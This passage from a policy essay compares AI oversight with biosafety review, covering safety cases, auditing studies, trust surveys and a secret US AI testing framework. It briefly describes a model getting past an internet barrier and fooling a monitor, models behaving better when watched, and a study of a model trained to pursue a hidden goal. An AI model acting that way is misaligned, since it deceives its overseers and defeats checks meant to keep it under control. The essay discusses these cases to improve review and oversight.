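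Adding reviewers will not help much unless they know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Companies also still decide whether to grant access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British government institute for testing.

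### Safety cases

OpenAI has also changed when it reviews its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

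A safety case for letting staff use a new model might rest on the claim that the model cannot do serious damage outside the company. Narrower claims would support this one, for example that the model has no live internet access, that a monitor would notice an attempt to get it, and that someone could stop the model in time. Each claim needs evidence. For the last, OpenAI could cite its central system for halting a job, which can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

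Reviewers can then challenge the argument's weakest point. Suppose tests suggest that the internet barrier and the monitor each fail against a determined model 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together only 1 time in 10,000. But a model clever enough to get through the barrier may also be clever enough to fool the monitor, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. A good safety case has to state the assumption that the failures are independent, which a list of passed tests would leave out.

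An early review also addresses Apollo's complaint about internal use, because it takes place before staff start relying on the model. The danger is that the people writing the safety case begin with the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the fault. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that had released ten models without disaster could easily assume the next one was safe for the same reason.

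### Do virology laboratories do better?

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks people tolerate conduct from AI companies that they would never accept from virologists. Her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as leaks from virus laboratories. One laboratory's viruses keep escaping and infecting its competitors while the owners boast about how dangerous their next virus will be. An increasingly alarmed member of the public asks why nobody outside is in charge. Virologists, she writes, answer to their institutions and must follow local, federal and sometimes international rules.

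Her comparison of the rules is fair. American scientists who work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and report any release, and they can go to prison for serious violations. Local biosafety committees must also approve much of the recombinant work. No American law requires a company to get similar approval before it trains a frontier model.

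Rasmussen is too generous to virology when she writes that its researchers "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The H5N1 experiments were government-funded and took place in approved high-containment laboratories, yet the government's biosecurity board recognised the danger only when it read the finished papers. There have also been accidents. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax bacteria, and the agency discovered that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The CDC closed the laboratories involved and stopped shipping samples from its high-containment laboratories while it investigated. OpenAI also chose to pause training after the break-ins, but there were no rules like those for pathogens under which a regulator could have ordered it to.

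An escaped virus can also keep spreading after the laboratory has closed, whereas the 2026 break-ins hurt nobody and, according to Amodei, did minimal economic damage. He fears far worse from more capable agents, however. A virologist can study the same strain for years, and the strain will not behave better when it is watched, as an AI model might. Strict rules of the kind Rasmussen describes would make AI companies report accidents and wait for permission, but that permission would be only as reliable as the tests used to predict how a new model will behave.

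### Testing the reviewers

Nobody yet knows how often AI reviewers miss serious faults, but researchers can measure this by planting faults for them to find. For an Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only question the model and didn't find it. This result supports giving reviewers the access those three teams had, although the model was far weaker than those of 2026 and the teams knew there was something to find.

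In a better test, researchers would plant different faults in some frontier models and none in others, tell the evaluators nothing about the faults, and give them only as long as a real review allows. If METR or Apollo found nine out of ten planted faults in a month, with few false alarms, a regulator could reasonably base decisions on their work. If they found only three, a report of no faults would be very weak evidence that a model had none.

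Before each release, evaluators could also record how likely they think particular failures are, then compare their forecasts with what happens over the following year. This would work only if companies had to report incidents. Gene therapy researchers submitted 652 reports late or not at all, which would have made almost any forecast look good. Giving two teams the same unredacted evidence would show whether their conclusions depend on who does the review, as the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper suggests they might.

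Speed should be measured separately, from the day evaluators first see a model to the day the company acts on their findings. If a sound review takes four months and a company replaces its models every two months, better tests will not be enough. The company would have to wait for the reviewers, as biologists did in 1976.

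## What earns the trust of researchers and the public?

Evaluators who found nine out of ten planted faults would deserve to be believed, but people might not believe them. A coordinating body needs the trust of both researchers and the public. Researchers have to show it their work honestly, and they can hide a good deal from reviewers they resent. The public has to accept its decisions, including a decision that an alarming new model is safe to release. The two groups trust different institutions, so a body designed to win over one may lose the other.

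### Whom AI researchers trust

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys that asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults the same questions. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of the experts and 62% of the public) or in companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%). Experts at universities were much more doubtful about companies than experts who worked at companies.

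Yet majorities of both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. People can want rules without trusting those who would write them, so a poll that measures only one of these attitudes is weak evidence about the other.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an older survey, asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). They gave the United Nations an average of 1.74, while the American public, answering a similar question, gave it 1.06. The researchers also rated scientific organisations highly and national militaries poorly. Most of them thought machine-learning institutions should check research for possible harm before publication.

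They answered in 2019, before chatbots made AI a political subject, and many people now in the field joined later. If these newcomers feel the same way, a review body attached to the UN or a scientific academy would start with more goodwill from researchers than one run by security agencies, on which the American system of 2026 relies heavily.

### When biologists accept review

Biologists have worked under compulsory review for fifty years, and their opinion of it depends partly on whether the committee does its job. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), researchers surveyed hundreds of these committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved some projects without consulting the full committee. Both practices broke the NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had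 no formal way to ensure that the relevant experiments reached the committee. The results were self-reported, and the committees that did not reply may have been worse.

Scientists can be content with a committee like that. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who later chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, joined it in 2007, shortly before the NIH decided that it was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. He told Undark that his colleagues were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping", and that some conversations became confrontational once the committee began to read their 50-to-100-page plans closely. Adelman did not yet have tenure, and he sometimes had to criticise the work of senior scientists like those who would decide his future. He still came to think that such committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from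 the university.

Scientists complain about the time review takes. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and funding agencies, 11,167 scientists who led federally funded projects estimated that they spent 44% of their research time on those projects meeting administrative requirements. Biosafety is a small part of that total, which also includes writing grant proposals and reports, but a new committee adds to a load that researchers already find heavy. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the city's extra reviews sometimes frustrate scientists with delays and don't necessarily make anyone safer.

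Fairness may matter as much as time. In a survey of NIH-funded American scientists that Martinson and colleagues reported in 2006, those who thought their institutions treated them unfairly were more likely to admit to misconduct. The survey could not show that unfairness caused the misconduct, since people who break rules may also be quicker to feel wronged. But the finding is consistent with what happened in 1976, when researchers were most annoyed at having to ask the NIH about every small change to a project. An AI committee could avoid some of that resentment by giving reasons for each refusal and dropping requirements that never reveal a problem.

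### Whom the public wants in charge

The largest recent study of what people want from AI regulation is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.28, above the midpoint of 4. Americans averaged 5.40, behind only the Chinese and the British, and Indians were lowest at 4.77.

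In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people were more supportive of regulating AI if they thought it was risky or knew more about it. Trust in government or technology firms made no clear difference. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a representative American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government were more likely to favour regulation and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needed regulation in general, while the 2023 survey covered slowing AI development or banning some kinds of it. People may want to trust a regulator more before they support giving it that much power.

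When polls include independent experts as an option, respondents tend to prefer them. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts, well ahead of the government or the companies themselves. This is encouraging for organisations such as METR, but Gallup did not specify who would pay the experts or who could remove them. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported similar findings from a survey of 2,000 people. University researchers ranked highest, but only 50% of the public had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The US military was a close second, although AI researchers rated militaries poorly.

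An American body would have a harder time winning trust abroad. In another 2025 survey, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans were split on their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on AI standards, allied governments would probably be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as a judge of international standards. The article also warns that the public would not trust a body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Critics of Asilomar made much the same complaint about its agenda.

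The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a similar survey on biotechnology in 1987. Of the 1,273 American adults surveyed, two-thirds thought genetic engineering would make life better, but 52% thought its products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger to people or the environment. Most said that if a federal agency and an environmental group disagreed about a product's risk, they would believe the environmental group. By then the RAC had been meeting in public for years and nobody had documented a public health disaster. Evidently, people could be hopeful about a technology without taking the government's word that it was safe.

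### What experiments can show

Polls about real institutions can't easily show which features matter, because the institutions differ in dozens of ways at once. Researchers can instead describe imaginary institutions, varying each feature separately. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did this with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

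Making safety the aim of a proposal had the largest effect, raising the chance that a respondent would choose it by 12 percentage points. Having governments rather than companies write the rules raised it by only about 3 points, and so did applying the rules internationally. These averages slightly understate the preferences, because the two proposals in a pair matched on any given feature about 43% of the time. In pairs that differed on who would write the rules, people must have chosen the government version about 53% of the time (a gap of 3 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5 points), and in pairs that differed on the aim, they must have chosen the safety version about 61% of the time.

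The preference for governments was also fragile. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, but Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI at work, respondents as a whole had no clear preference either. The preference for governments was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third blocks of questions than in the first. The overall average was 3 points, so the preference in the first block was only about 1 point. Many people apparently had no firm opinion about who should write the rules until they had thought about it for a few minutes.

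This experiment did not vary openness, independence or lay membership, and it measured which proposal people preferred, not whether they trusted anyone. Researchers have tested those features mainly outside AI. In *The Legitimacy of Representation* (2018), Arnesen and Peters asked Norwegians whether they would accept a political decision, and varied the group that made it. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group that resembled them and from experts on the subject. That gives some support to mixed committees like GMAG, the British group that reserved seats for trade unionists.

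The results on openness are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues showed people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about government decisions. Greater openness had weak, sometimes negative effects on trust. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), De Fine Licht and colleagues used fictional scenarios about decisions in schools. Openness made people more willing to accept how a decision was reached, but leaders who decided in private and then carefully explained their reasons usually did just as well. Meeting in public was better only when the discussion came close to an ideal exchange of arguments.

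If this holds for AI, a review body could keep its discussions private and lose little trust, as long as it published its reasons. But a decision about a school is easy to understand, and nobody involved has billions at stake. People may be less satisfied with an explanation when they suspect a company influenced it.

Experiments like these have other limits. The respondents read a few lines about an imaginary body, which has no record to judge, and answer at once with nothing at stake. Their answers also don't show whether a company would obey the body or a researcher would tell it the truth. In real life people also encounter the features together, so an American who likes the idea of government review may dislike it under a particular president. Finally, a simple experiment that asked each person one yes-or-no question would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an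 effect of 3 percentage points, so a smaller study that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

Much of the advice given to AI developers and governments goes beyond this evidence. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that 16 organisations encourage developers to involve the public, partly because they expect this to increase understanding and trust. That is plausible, but the passages it quotes from their guidance contain no measurements of the effect. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at how Australia, Colombia and the United States had asked citizens to comment on AI policy. None of the three made a special effort to hear from a varied public, and Aaronson and Moreno doubt that the process will build trust, because policymakers neither listened nor responded to people's concerns.

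### Fifty years of openness in biosafety

The RAC's record covers a longer period than any experiment. From 1979 the committee debated and voted in public, and its supporters thought this earned public trust. Al Gore, then a senator, wrote in 1985 that the RAC had enhanced public confidence in biotechnology (quoted in Hammond, 2020, *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*). Hammond, who campaigns for stricter biosafety, thinks the committee also had "propaganda" value for the industry, but he wants something like it back. When the NIH proposed to end the committee's reviews of gene therapy trials, Jesse Gelsinger's father urged the agency not to.

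Local committees were much less open. In 2004 Hammond, who then ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog, faxed 390 of them asking for their meeting minutes. The NIH required them to keep minutes and give copies to anyone who asked. Many universities refused, and some could not show that their committee was active. Hammond recalled that the committee at Utah State, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had not met for about ten years, "or maybe ever".

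On 14 May 2004, the NIH wrote to all the committees about queries it had received on preparing minutes and giving the public access to them (Patterson, 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). The NIH also investigated Hammond's complaints. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reports that Hammond judged 218 college and university committees by their replies. The NIH and the committees answered that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. That may excuse a committee for being slow to send its minutes, but hardly for not meeting. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, in The UCSD Guardian, reports that fewer than 5% of the 439 committees in another Sunshine Project survey gave the public an "adequate" view of their work. Hammond set the standard for "adequate", so the refusals and missing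 records are stronger evidence than the percentage.

Undark repeated the test on a small scale in October 2021, when it asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. New York University's medical centre made the reporter travel to a conference room to watch an online meeting with a press officer and a member of the legal staff.

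The meetings went rather well. At Columbia, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study the viruses that cause SARS and MERS had adequate plans to keep the two from mixing. Outside members are supposed to ask that kind of question, and the public would not have known that anyone had. But the outside members are often scientists or biosafety specialists. Hammond says that universities frequently appoint their own retired professors, who are unlikely to challenge former colleagues.

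The NIH finally changed the rule in 2025. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), released in March, requires committees to post the minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June on a public website as soon as they approve them. The NIH also publishes a list of each committee's members and their roles. It described the committees as "essential in building trust" on behalf of biomedical research, though nobody seems to have measured public trust before and after the change.

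Institutions can still black out parts of the minutes. The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) interpreted the rule as letting it hide a project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, or campus or national security. The NIH's own committee in Bethesda has followed the new practice. Its March 2026 minutes, posted by NIH (2026), list the members by name and role, including two with no ties to the institution. An activist who wanted to repeat the 2004 audit could now do much of it online, without waiting for anyone to reply.

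### A closed panel for the most dangerous experiments

For research that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, the government took the opposite approach. In 2017 it set up a review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), under which a panel of federal officials would judge certain experiments before the government agreed to fund them. Hammond points out that the government did not publish the panel members' names, and that the panel had no authority over privately funded work.

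In February 2019, *Science* revealed that the panel had approved new work by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose bird flu experiments had caused the 2011 argument over publication. The government had not announced the decision. It said it could not release the panel's reviews because they contained proprietary information and details about grant competition. The panel may have had good reasons for its approval, but critics could not examine them. Some scientists who accepted the need for review publicly attacked the secrecy.

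A replacement policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for a public source of information about this research, including projects the government had stopped. The government missed the deadline but has since issued a policy that puts an Independent Third-Party Review Board in charge of federal oversight. The board will correct P3CO's worst fault if it explains its decisions. People would learn more about what scientists are doing from a list of projects alone, but not why anyone thinks the work is safe.

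### The secret framework for testing AI

The American government has been even more secretive about AI. In June, it told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing reports on what frontier models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Around the same time, Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Officials announced at the start of August that this framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

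In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This secrecy strengthens the fear of capture, because a small developer that does not know which models the framework covers cannot prepare for a review or tell whether officials are treating it like its larger rivals.

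Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court on 1 September over the government's secret framework for evaluating AI models. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing but argues that officials are choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release their products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for it in October.

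On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of the withheld records. The framework is only seven pages long, as is a draft executive order that the government treats as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

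Just over a week later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing body, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request may have been meant only to improve coordination. But the criteria and results are both secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the White House wanted it released.

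The table compares these systems.

| System | Its rules | Who takes part | Its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC, from 1979 | Public, with changes announced in advance | Members named | Debated and voted on in public |
| Local biosafety committees before June 2025 | Public | Names sent to the NIH | Minutes on request, often late or refused |
| Local biosafety committees since June 2025 | Public | Members named online | Minutes online, with some parts removed |
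| P3CO | Public | Unnamed federal officials | Not published |
| US framework for testing AI, 2026 | Secret | Agencies known; trusted partners secret | Reasons not published |

### What a review body should keep secret

Some of this secrecy is justified. The government says its list of trusted partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists, which competitors would want to see. The contents of a hacking test also have to stay secret, since a developer could train a model to pass it and a criminal might learn from it. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the most valuable targets in the world for foreign spies, a risk FINRA has never faced.

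Biologists have similar concerns. Several specialists told Undark that publishing a laboratory's location can put it at risk, and that scientists fear harassment, which virologists in particular have suffered since the Covid-19 pandemic. Rebecca Moritz, Colorado State's biosafety director, supports openness as long as it does not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's safety. But Boston University, which runs a laboratory that studies Ebola, voluntarily posts all its committee's minutes, which suggests that most other laboratories can also explain their work in public.

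The dangerous details are usually a small part of what people want to know. Suppose a review body blocks a company from releasing a model because the model can break into hospital computers. The body could publish the model's name, the dates of the review, the type of danger, the vote and a paragraph of reasons. It could leave out the software flaw the model used and the instructions that made it attack. Hospitals would learn that they should strengthen their defences, and other developers would learn what behaviour leads the body to block a model. The body could publish the flaw once someone had fixed it.

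By that standard, the government has a reasonable case for keeping the names of trusted partners secret and a much weaker one for keeping its legal authority secret. The seven-page framework is harder to judge. The government argues that releasing classified material would cause "grave damage to national security". That claim could be true even though companies have seen the text, because the government can share classified material with companies whose staff have clearances. But the government also insists that it cannot safely release even one passage on its own. A judge could read the pages in private and decide whether that is true.

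A confidential reader would help with other secrets too. British MPs have asked Anthropic for a private copy of METR's redacted assessment, and a congressional committee could likewise read the American framework in confidence. The public would then have someone other than the White House to rely on, but would still have to trust the politicians who had read it.

### Does openness raise trust?

Openness mostly helps people decide whom to trust, but it does not reliably make them trust more. Suppose there are 100 biosafety committees, of which 60 do good work and 40 do not. A resident who knows only this should have 60% confidence in each committee. The committees then publish their minutes, which look reassuring for 90% of the good committees and 30% of the bad ones. Of the 66 reassuring sets of minutes, 54 come from good committees, so the resident's confidence in those 66 committees should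 rise to 82%. Only 6 of the other 34 sets come from good committees, so confidence in those 34 should fall to 18%, which leaves average confidence across all 100 committees at 60%.

The resident has gained a lot by being able to tell most of the good committees from the bad, but the committees as a group are no more trusted than before. Openness can raise average trust in two ways. People may have been too suspicious at the start, in which case the evidence should reassure them. Or the committees may improve because someone is watching. A committee that has not met for ten years cannot easily post minutes every few months, so it would have to start meeting or admit that it does not.

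Few residents will read the minutes. Undark found that members of the public rarely attend meetings even where they can, and Adelman doubts that the NIH's hopes for public participation are met anywhere. Openness works mainly through reporters, activists and rival experts who have the time and knowledge to check. Hammond's audit probably, and rightly, lowered trust in the committees among those who heard about it.

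Publishing information is also no use if people can't act on it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines Canada's public register of the AI systems its government uses and finds that the entries give affected people little information about how decisions are made or how to challenge them. It argues that such a register may "stabilize public trust at the surface level" but erode it over time. The paper covers only one register, and nobody has yet measured the decline it predicts. Still, its argument suggests judging an AI review body by whether a small developer or a worried citizen could use what the body publishes to show that it had made a mistake, and whether the body would then have to respond.

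The NIH's draft biosafety policy would require institutions to post their incident reports online, which could soon let researchers measure how publishing these reports affects trust. They could survey people who live near the laboratories now, and again a year after the first reports appear. Surveying people near laboratories outside the policy would help to separate its effect from that of changes in the news. Comparing institutions that have few serious accidents with those that have many would be even more informative. If trust rose equally near both, the reports would be reassuring people without informing them about the safety of their local laboratory.
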